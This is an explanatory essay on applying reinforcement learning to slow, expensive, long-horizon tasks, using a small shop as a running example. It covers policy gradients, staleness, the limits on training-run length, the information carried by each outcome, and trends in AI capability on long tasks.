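# Reinforcement learning on slow, costly and long-horizon real-world tasks

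## What reinforcement learning needs, and what makes a task slow or costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a numerical score for what it did. It first became famous through games. More recently, developers have used it to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can run and grade thousands of attempts in minutes. People would also like such agents to take over tasks like running a business, treating a patient, tuning a factory or completing a research project. One attempt at such a task may take weeks, cost real money and have lasting effects. Whether reinforcement learning still works under those conditions depends on which parts of it need many quick, inexpensive attempts.

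### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose an agent runs a small shop for one quarter, or 91 days. Each morning it sees the stock on the shelves, the cash in the bank, yesterday's sales and the date. These are the visible part of the state, which also includes hidden information such as what the customers are thinking. The agent then takes actions, such as ordering forty cases of lemonade or cutting the price of bread. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which for the shop could be the day's profit.

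One complete run through the quarter is called an episode or rollout. The record of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received is called a trajectory. If the agent makes ten decisions a day, the episode has a horizon of 910 decisions and a duration of 91 days.

The agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Often the designer discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With daily rewards and γ = 0.99, profit on the last day counts for about 40% of its face value when viewed from the first day. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret γ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With daily steps, that is 100 days at γ = 0.99 and 10 days at γ = 0.9. A shop agent with the lower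 value would have little reason to order goods that take three weeks to arrive.

### One update, and the group-relative version

Policy-gradient methods make actions from better-than-expected episodes more likely and the others less likely. The agent runs an episode with its current policy. For each decision, the training program compares the return that followed with a baseline, the return that the agent could have expected anyway. It then shifts the parameters a little, in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen action if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative:

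θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, G for the return after the decision and b for the baseline. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. An update sums such terms over all decisions in a batch of episodes.

Suppose that a quarter usually earns 10,000 and this one earned 12,000. Every decision made on the first morning is then credited with +2,000, even a bad one such as ordering umbrellas before a drought. Working out which decisions caused the outcome is called credit assignment, and a single episode does not provide enough information to do it. Averaging over many episodes helps because bad umbrella orders turn up more often in quarters that earn less. Subtracting the baseline, here the usual 10,000, reduces noise. Without it,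 every profitable quarter would make all the actions taken in it more likely. The baseline does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and its contributions to the updates therefore cancel on average.

For language models a common way to get a baseline is to attempt the same task several times. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a reasoning model with this approach, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers one question many times, and each answer i receives an advantage, which takes the place of G − b:

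Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to learning.

This saves the developer from training a second network, a critic, to predict returns, but it requires more attempts. An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same question, so developers often sample far more answers per question than they would with alternative methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Long tasks also make attempts harder to compare. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, quotes the developers of the language model GLM-5.2, who went back to a critic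 for long tasks. Their software splits very long trajectories into pieces when it summarises earlier work, so attempts at the same task yield different numbers of pieces of very different lengths. A critic lets the model learn from each attempt without comparing it with others.

### Whose experience the agent learns from

Learning is on-policy when the episodes come from the policy being updated, and off-policy when they come from another one. The boundary is less sharp in practice. DeepSeek's program generated 8,192 answers at a time and then made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the policy had changed 15 times since it produced the data. This lag is called staleness. To correct for it, the method multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that wrote it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*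 (2025) explains that this weighting approximates the update that fresh answers would have produced. DeepSeek also clipped the ratio, which removes the incentive to keep pushing an answer's probability further based on old answers, and added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

The shop's agent could go much further off-policy and learn from the previous manager's records. The manager is then the behaviour policy, the source of the logged decisions. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to learn a better policy without any new trials, while behaviour cloning trains the agent to copy the manager's actions.

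### Why games and short problems suit the method

DeepSeek's run took place under favourable conditions. The reward came from rules. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran submitted code against test cases, and a smaller check covered the format. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The company made 10,400 updates in about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts at less than four cents each, with an update about every 69 seconds. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

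So the attempts were fast, cheap and easy to grade. They were also resettable, because the question is the same on the sixteenth attempt as on the first and a wrong answer damages nothing. Games share these features. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion human drivers in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo*. It learned entirely in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and then raced with a fixed policy. In their view, such successes commonly depend on extensive interaction with the environment, or with a faithful simulator of it, and on the environment staying much the same after training.

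### What real tasks combine

An early and influential statement of what goes wrong elsewhere came from Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, who named nine challenges. The longer version by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, moved scarce samples to the top of the list and delays from last place to second. In its order, with the shop as illustration, the challenges are:

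1. learning on the live system from limited samples (the shop offers four quarters a year);
2. delays in sensing, acting or reward (deliveries take weeks);
3. large numbers of possible states and actions (a thousand products, each with its own price);
4. constraints that the agent should never or rarely break (the rent falls due whatever the agent is trying out);
5. a system that is only partly visible, or that drifts (customers do not give their reasons);
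6. rewards that are vague or combine several aims (profit now against loyalty later);
7. the need to act quickly (a customer is waiting at the till);
8. training from the fixed logs of another policy (the old manager's books);
9. explaining the policy to the people in charge (the owner wants to know why the bread got cheaper).

The 2021 paper also tested most of these difficulties in simulation. It trained two leading algorithms of the time for 30,000 episodes on each of four control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a humanoid figure walk, and added the difficulties in controlled amounts. Delays of up to 20 steps in observations or actions hurt performance, while rewards had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance dropped clearly, although the humanoid suffered sooner. But a delay of 100 steps takes almost no time in a simulator, and the algorithms had 30,000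 episodes to learn despite it. The shop would need 7,500 years to supply as many. The result is therefore evidence about delay only when attempts are plentiful, which they are not on slow tasks.

The main difficulties of slow tasks are easier to judge one at a time, because each affects a different part of the method. For instance, a task's duration has little to do with its number of decisions. A computer can play through a chess game of eighty moves in a moment, while a farmer who picks a fertiliser makes one decision and waits a season for the harvest. When a task involves many decisions, it is harder to tell which of them mattered. This credit-assignment problem hardly arises in the one-decision case, which researchers call a contextual bandit, however long the wait. A long duration delays the feedback that the method learns from, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems in which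 a single control step lasts from an hour to several months.

An hour of robot time or a ruined batch of chemicals can be expensive even if the episode is short, and methods that make sixteen attempts at each task multiply the expense. Language-model episodes also cost more as they get longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 newsletter essay, put answers in training at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and the longer tasks then under discussion at 1 million to 100 million.

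An outcome can also arrive long after the last decision. The effects of a medical treatment may show hours or months later, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite recommendation systems where it takes weeks to find out whether a suggestion was good. The shop's takings are known every evening, but the loss of customers driven away by a price rise may only become noticeable next quarter, after the episode has ended.

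Many real-world tasks also can't be reset between attempts. For software tasks, developers give each attempt a fresh copy of the computer environment. Even that takes effort. Wolfe quotes a team that started 512 copies in parallel for every round of training, which crashed the program managing them until the team spread the load over many machines. Nobody can copy a street with its customers and weather. An owner with sixteen branches could run sixteen attempts at once, but the branches differ, so comparing each attempt with the group's average would reward the agent partly for being in a richer town.

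Reinforcement learning agents explore by trying actions that may turn out badly. This is harmless in a game, but in the real world the damage is sometimes irreversible. Physical systems can destroy themselves. Gazi and colleagues give a less dramatic example from health apps that send advice to a phone. A person who finds the messages annoying deletes the app, and the agent can no longer help that patient or collect data from them. Logs are a poor guide to which actions cause such harm, because careful operators rarely take them.

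Finally, the environment can change while the agent learns. Pumps wear out and people's tastes change. Gazi and colleagues note that digital health technology can change how actions affect results within a few years. This drift is much worse when tasks take a long time. If an agent collects four episodes a year, the first ones may be out of date before it has enough to learn from.

### Three meanings of "long"

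People call a task long because a skilled person needs many hours to do it, because the agent runs for many hours, or because feedback from the world takes a long time to arrive. These reasons need not occur together.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the first with its "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of an episode. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work on its own. It estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

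According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The difference in calendar time grows with the length of the task, because people work only part of each day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts a month of human work as 167 hours. An agent running around the clock would finish that work in about a week at human speed, or in less than two days at four times human speed.

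Faster processors do not shorten the third quantity, the world's response time. Suppose a human manager spends an hour a day on the shop's decisions, or 91 hours in the quarter, and the agent spends 30 seconds on each of its 910 decisions, or about seven and a half hours in all. The episode still lasts 91 days, because customers arrive at their own pace. A large programming project takes weeks of human labour but perhaps only a day or two of computation, and its tests finish within minutes. The project could well be the longer task by METR's measure, yet a developer could run it dozens of times in the 91 days that one shop episode takes.

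## How episode duration limits the number of updates

A developer with 512 copies of a task can run 512 episodes in the time that one takes, but updates must happen in sequence. Each update should use episodes from the current policy or a recent one, and the current policy does not exist until the previous update is complete. Training therefore uses successive batches of episodes, and longer episodes mean fewer updates in a given time.

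### The time formula

Suppose the starting policy, version 0, runs a batch of episodes in parallel, each lasting L. When the batch is complete, the training program updates the policy, and version 1 runs the next batch. In this scheme, U updates take U × L.

The developer can go faster by tolerating some staleness, the number of updates that the policy has had since the version that produced an episode. If the limit is d, a batch begun by version v is still usable when the policy has reached version v + d, and that update produces version v + d + 1. So d + 1 updates fit into the duration of one episode, with d + 1 batches under way at staggered times:

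T ≈ U × L / (d + 1)

Some software loads new parameters into an agent in the middle of an episode, so Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, average the lag over all the tokens of an episode. They also separate the lag that builds up while the episode runs from the lag that builds up while it waits in a queue afterwards. On mathematics problems, much of the queueing was avoidable, and by discarding surplus episodes they matched the performance of fully synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time. If an episode takes a week, most of the lag can build up before it ends, and better queueing would not reduce that part.

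The formula assumes that the update takes no time, that the outcome is known when the episode ends, and that there are enough copies to run d + 1 batches at once. It also assumes that all episodes last equally long, but in practice a batch waits for its slowest episode unless the developer cuts that episode off. The training program in *Maco-RL* (2026) stops every attempt after an hour, and on some tasks after 40 minutes if 80% of the group has finished. Stopping early would be harder if the episode were a quarter of running a shop, because the result depends on the final weeks. The most doubtful assumption is that U stays the same when d increases.

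### Why raising d harms learning

An update computed from old episodes corrects the faults of the policy that produced them. The current policy may no longer have those faults, in which case the update overcorrects. Someone in a shower with slow pipes makes the same mistake when they turn the tap further before the first turn has changed the water temperature.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, observed this in a small language model learning mathematics. Consecutive updates pointed in almost unrelated directions when the data was fresh, but became strongly aligned when it was stale. Training on stale data eventually collapsed, near update 220 with a lag of 8, near 150 with a lag of 16 and near 130 with a lag of 32. Their remedy shrinks the part of an update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update when the overlap is extreme. This kept training stable even when the data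 was very stale. Staleness can also slow learning without causing collapse. When Li and colleagues varied the permitted lag on a larger model, early progress was slower with more lag, and the delay was greatest at a lag of 8.

A lag of a few updates seems tolerable. *DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of data quality when the lag is limited to three updates. Its model's success rate rose by only 0.113 percentage points per update, so answers from three updates ago came from a policy at most 0.34 points worse. That argument is weaker for a short run, where the policy changes more between versions. If 50 updates have to raise the success rate by 50 points, a lag of three updates corresponds to about three points. In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning gives a looser rule of thumb from her team's experience, that a lag of up to eight updates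 is acceptable. She adds that episodes lasting weeks would exceed this limit and leave the processors idle.

### A worked example

An illustrative run of 50 updates with 512 episodes each requires 25,600 episodes. The batch size, 32 × 16, matches *DeepSeek-R1*. Fifty updates is a low count. The language model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) had 1,480 updates of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the report calls a small number.

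| Duration of one episode | 50 updates, d = 0 | 50 updates, d = 3 | 1,480 updates, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100 hours | 25 hours | about 4 months |
| 1 week | 50 weeks | 12.5 weeks | about 28 years |
| 90 days | about 12 years | about 3 years | about 365 years |

Some systems, such as *QwenGyre* (2026), already use episodes that last hours, and at that length the waiting is a nuisance that good scheduling can reduce. If each episode lasts a week, the run takes a year. If each lasts three months, most of the reasons for starting the run will no longer apply by the time it finishes.

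The cost depends on the number of episodes and not on their order:

cost = U × B × c

where B is the number of episodes per update and c the price of one. At $10 per episode the 25,600 episodes cost $256,000, at $1,000 they cost $25.6 million and at $5,000 they cost $128 million. Staleness leaves this bill unchanged unless slower learning makes extra updates necessary.

Large developers already spend sums of this order. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize of about $2,400 in computing per task during training. They put the price of building a task at $200 to $2,000. If each update in the example used 32 new tasks, the run would need 1,600 tasks, which would cost $3.84 million in computing and another $0.32 million to $3.2 million to build. They also cite a report that Anthropic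 discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. A company of that size could afford $128 million, though it is a large sum, but no amount of money would shorten an episode that lasts a quarter.

### The nine-month limit

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for frontier developers. The reasoning comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best model by a certain date. Starting later gives the developer better hardware and algorithms but less time to use them. If hardware and algorithms improve at a combined exponential rate of g per year, the product of their quality and the remaining time is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years.

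In Epoch's later figures, algorithms improve threefold per year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and its reciprocal is 8.6 months. Epoch's confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

With nine months taken as 270 days, the longest episode that fits is

L = 270 × (d + 1) / U days

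To complete 50 updates without staleness, episodes can last at most 5.4 days, or 21.6 days with d = 3. For 1,480 updates, the limit is about 4.4 hours without staleness, or 17.5 hours with d = 3. A week-long episode fits only the 21.6-day limit, and an episode that lasts a quarter of a year exceeds all four.

However, the limit is less strict here than in ordinary training. Epoch considered runs that keep expensive chips busy, but a program waiting for a shop's results would leave them mostly idle, so better chips are a weaker reason to delay. Better algorithms still matter, because a rival who starts six months later may need fewer updates. Counting only algorithmic progress gives a limit of about 11 months. A hospital without such rivals might reasonably accept a two-year run. A policy can also be useful while it is still learning. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding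 model that learns from its users' reactions, with a new version every five hours. At that pace, 1,480 updates would take 308 days, but customers could use each version along the way.

### What parallel copies can and cannot do

Adding copies shortens a run only up to a point. With n copies, n episodes finish in each period L, so the run also takes at least U × B × L / n. The longer of the two minimum times applies. To get the full benefit of d = 3 in the example, the developer needs 2,048 copies instead of 512.

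Software tasks can run more episodes in parallel by renting more machines. A laboratory with 20 benches and day-long experiments would need 1,280 days, or about three and a half years, to run the 25,600 episodes. With 512 benches, it would need 50 days. Tolerating staleness would not help, because the benches are already busy. Adding benches would shorten the total time, but not the time each culture takes to grow.

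Running episodes in parallel is harder when they depend on patients or markets. A hospital that sees 500 patients a year with a certain condition would need 51 years to collect the episodes, however many copies of the agent it ran. An owner who opened 512 shops in one town would have them competing for the same customers, so the episodes would no longer be separate trials of the same task. A shop that cut its prices might earn more than the group's average by taking sales from the others, and the update would reinforce the price cut even though the owner gained nothing overall.

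Changing the policy can take time too. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of medicine, education and recommendation systems, where data from many people may arrive quickly but each new policy must first pass internal tests. In a run of 50 updates, a two-week review before each update would add 100 weeks.

A developer with plenty of copies can, to some extent, use larger batches and make fewer updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 processor-hours to study how to divide a budget of attempts. With 32 problems per batch, they tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem and found no further benefit beyond about 512. They conclude that parallel attempts and successive updates are not interchangeable. The best step size grew with the square root of the batch size. If doubling the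 step size halved the number of updates needed, going from 50 updates to 25 would require batches four times as large and double the total to 51,200 episodes.

Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of problems, that the number of rounds of fresh data needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to the horizon, even if each round is large. An agent that can't yet get through the early stages of a task collects little information about the later ones. In their medical example, patients whose first treatment fails may refuse to continue, so the agent learns nothing about the second. Fewer rounds can be enough if episodes start from a wide range of situations.

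Many tasks are easier than the worst case. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move from scratch with only 5 to 10 rounds of data collection, each with 100,000 or 200,000 steps. After each round, their program learned to predict how the robot's body responds to an action, then updated the policy many times on episodes generated from those predictions. U in the time formula then counts the rounds of real data rather than all the updates, so ten rounds that each last a quarter would take two and a half years. But the method relies on good predictions, and a shop's customers are likely to be harder to predict than a simulated robot.

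### Starting from a stronger model

The other way to reduce U is to start with a policy that already succeeds fairly often. Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail and each group consists of 16 attempts at the same task. At a success rate of 0.5%, only about 8% of groups contain a success, and the rest contribute nothing to learning. The share of groups with a success rises to 43% at a success rate of 3.5%, and to nearly all groups at 30%. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time.

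*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by training language models to produce a particular film quotation. A model that initially did so 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 updates, then learned the task almost perfectly. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% reached only 10%. Models trained on the quotation beforehand learned quickly. With week-long episodes, 40 updates would mean paying for 40 weeks of attempts without knowing whether training would work.

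In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) derived a similar relation for a simplified language model. Their bound on the number of updates is inversely proportional to the starting model's chance of a correct answer, so making a correct answer ten times as likely cuts the bound to about a tenth. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, the number of updates can grow exponentially with answer length. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned from fewer samples, though the gains diminished as models grew.

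If a stronger starting model cut the example from 50 updates to 10, and each batch still provided enough learning signal, the run would need 5,120 episodes. At $1,000 each, they would cost $5.1 million instead of $25.6 million. The longest episode that fits within nine months would rise to 27 days, or 108 days with d = 3. Episodes lasting a 90-day quarter would then fit for the first time, and the run would take about seven and a half months. However, the first four of its ten updates would all use episodes from the starting model, because no episode from an updated model would have finished by then.

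## How much one outcome teaches, and whether that has slowed progress

The example run of 50 updates yields 25,600 outcomes. If each is only a pass or a fail, they fit into 3.2 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. Slow tasks may therefore be limited by information as well as by time and money, because their outcomes may contain too little to teach a difficult skill. The same worry applies to language models on long software tasks, and it led some observers to expect AI progress to slow as those tasks got longer.

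### Bits per token

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified the shortage in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. He measured information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

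In pre-training, a model can learn from every token. It can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, because that is how many it takes to identify a token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. If the model already knows how common each token is, the limit is about 11 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token late in training, when the context makes most tokens easy to guess. He checked this against rough figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose 10¹² parameters hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits. It was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it has about 3 bits of storage per token.

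With a pass-or-fail reward, a model must write a whole answer before it learns anything, and it then learns at most 1 bit of information from the result. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for the first reasoning models, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens, including those it read, on each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guesses that about 1 million of them were output. When a task needs more than a million tokens of output, the reward provides less than a millionth of a bit per output token.

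Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A score for partial success can carry more than 1 bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether the model completed its task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does. He still thinks that a millionfold difference has practical effects, and he expects it to limit breadth, so that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but does little for others. Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents followed that pattern, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another.

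A slow task changes which of these ratios matters. If the shop's agent writes 1,000 tokens for each of its 910 decisions, it produces 910,000 tokens per quarter and learns at most 1 bit from whether the quarter met its profit target. Producing the tokens takes a few hours, but the owner has to wait 91 days to find out whether it did.

### How the pass rate changes the amount

Two factors determine how fast a model can learn from outcomes:

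bits per unit of computation = episodes per unit of computation × bits per episode

The same product works with days or dollars in place of computation. Long durations and high prices reduce the first factor. The second depends on the pass rate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a result that everyone expected teaches nothing. For a pass-or-fail outcome the average information is the entropy

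H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail outcome provides exactly 1 bit of information on average. At 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014 bits. Because 99 in 100 attempts fail, the average is about 0.08 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per episode | Bits from a batch of 512 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 41 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 240 |
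| 50% | 1.00 | 512 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 240 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 41 |

A demonstration is informative even when the model rarely succeeds. If there is one correct answer and the model gave it a 1% chance, seeing that answer always provides the full 6.6 bits. Pre-training can therefore teach a model that knows almost nothing, whereas outcomes teach it very little until it starts to succeed. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, which corresponds to about 0.14 to 0.19 bits per attempt. Low pass rates also make the updates noisier.

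Ord points out that many practical uses require a success rate above 99%, which is at the other end of the table. A policy that already succeeds 99% of the time learns as little from an average attempt as one that succeeds 1% of the time. A hospital or factory would therefore have to run many successful episodes to find the rare failures that the agent could still learn from.

The 1-bit limit applies only to the final verdict. A quarter in the shop also produces 91 days of sales figures, which show how customers respond to prices whether or not the quarter ends well. A policy gradient with a single reward at the end makes no use of these figures, but methods that learn to predict the environment do learn from such intermediate data. This is one reason the simulated robots of Matsushima and colleagues needed so few rounds of data.

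### Few bits about the right thing

Counting bits alone underestimates what reinforcement learning can achieve. DeepSeek's run made about 5.3 million attempts, so its right-or-wrong verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pre-training would supply that much information from 1.8 million tokens, the length of about fifteen novels. Yet the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run, and nobody would expect that gain from training on fifteen more mathematics books.

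The likely explanation extends Ord's remark about the value of bits. Pre-training teaches a model to predict everything in a text, including names, spelling, tone and trivia, and very little of this affects whether it can solve an equation. The outcome of an attempt directly measures what the developer wants. A pretrained model also has most of the necessary knowledge already, so reinforcement learning only has to make it use its successful methods more often.

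A rough calculation shows how little information it can take to make a model reliable at something it occasionally gets right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its information-theoretic distance from a policy that always behaves as the model does in its successful attempts is log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 6.6 bits at 1% and 20 bits at one in a million. As successes get rarer, the amount to be learned grows slowly, but the information from each attempt shrinks fast. At 1%, each attempt yields 0.081 bits, so learning 6.6 bits takes about 80 attempts. At one in a million, learning 20 bits takes about 930,000. Real training is much less efficient, but the contrast remains. Reinforcement learning fails on rare skills because the model hardly ever displays them by chance, even if the change it needs is small.

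This explains why strong language models improve within tens or hundreds of updates, while game-playing agents that started from nothing needed vast amounts of practice. It also explains why the model with the higher starting pass rate learned far more in the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, and why developers use "mid-training", in which they first train a model on text that resembles the coming tasks. The text cheaply supplies many bits and raises the pass rate, and reinforcement learning then refines the model.

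However, this explanation implies that outcomes cannot teach a skill that requires a lot of new information, such as a language the model has never seen. Improvement is also likely to be limited to tasks similar to the rewarded ones, much as Ord suspected. A company that wants an agent to run an unusual chemical process cannot assume that pre-training has supplied most of the necessary skill.

Real outcomes are also a less reliable measure of an agent's strategy than mathematics answers are. A well-run shop can have a bad quarter because of roadworks outside. Suppose that half the strategies an agent tries are good, and that luck reverses the result in 30% of quarters. Each outcome then provides 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits, of information about whether the strategy was good, where H is the binary entropy function. The agent would need more than eight quarters to learn as much as it would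 from one noise-free result.

### What more training buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated how much models improve with additional reinforcement learning. Developers can use extra computation for training or for inference, which means letting the finished model write longer reasoning each time someone uses it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing how each affected accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

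Both curves are nearly straight when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by ten. The line for training is about half as steep, so the same gain in accuracy takes about twice as many tenfold increases in computation. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much training. A later chart for o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as computation increases 10,000-fold. Read literally, the two charts imply increases of about 4,300-fold and 7,400-fold for the same 60-point gain, so 10,000 is a rounded figure.

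On both charts, ten times as much training adds about 16 percentage points. If a slow task followed a similar trend, and the number of episodes grew in proportion to training, gaining another 16 points after the example run would take 256,000 episodes in total. At $1,000 per episode, the cost would rise from $25.6 million to $256 million.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first, because developers had been doing so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by less than a tenth, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training alone. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected scaling reinforcement learning to bring perhaps one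 or two more jumps in reasoning ability before it stopped being cheap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often looks like a better use of computation than more training. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original charts and the slopes are based on a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, an improved recipe gained accuracy more than twice as fast as the group-relative method. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and developers have probably become more efficient since.

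Epoch AI also argues that expensive inference gets cheaper quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At that rate, the cost would fall fivefold in a year, the lower end of Epoch's rough estimate of five- to tenfold. Ord's comparison therefore fairly describes two models on one mathematics test, but it is weak evidence for a lasting rate of exchange. Cheaper inference doesn't help the shop, though, because most of the cost of its episodes isn't for computing.

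### Whether progress slowed

If longer tasks yield less information per unit of computation, progress should slow as models take on longer ones. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for good answers to several questions about AI, including why the slowdown had not been more noticeable.

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra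 now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours is a 22-fold increase, or about four and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would have taken about 31 months from o3's release in April 2025, but it took at most 19. METR added much longer tasks in the meantime, so the 110-minute and 40-hour figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large to suggest a slowdown.

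METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated, rather than measured, how long people needed for them. The trend is less uncertain. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

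Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the growth since o3, which has all been above 30 minutes.

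Most forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected METR's stricter horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd attributes his own errors partly to being unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he picked numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. His record shows that an expectation of slower growth was wrong, but it does not identify the cause.

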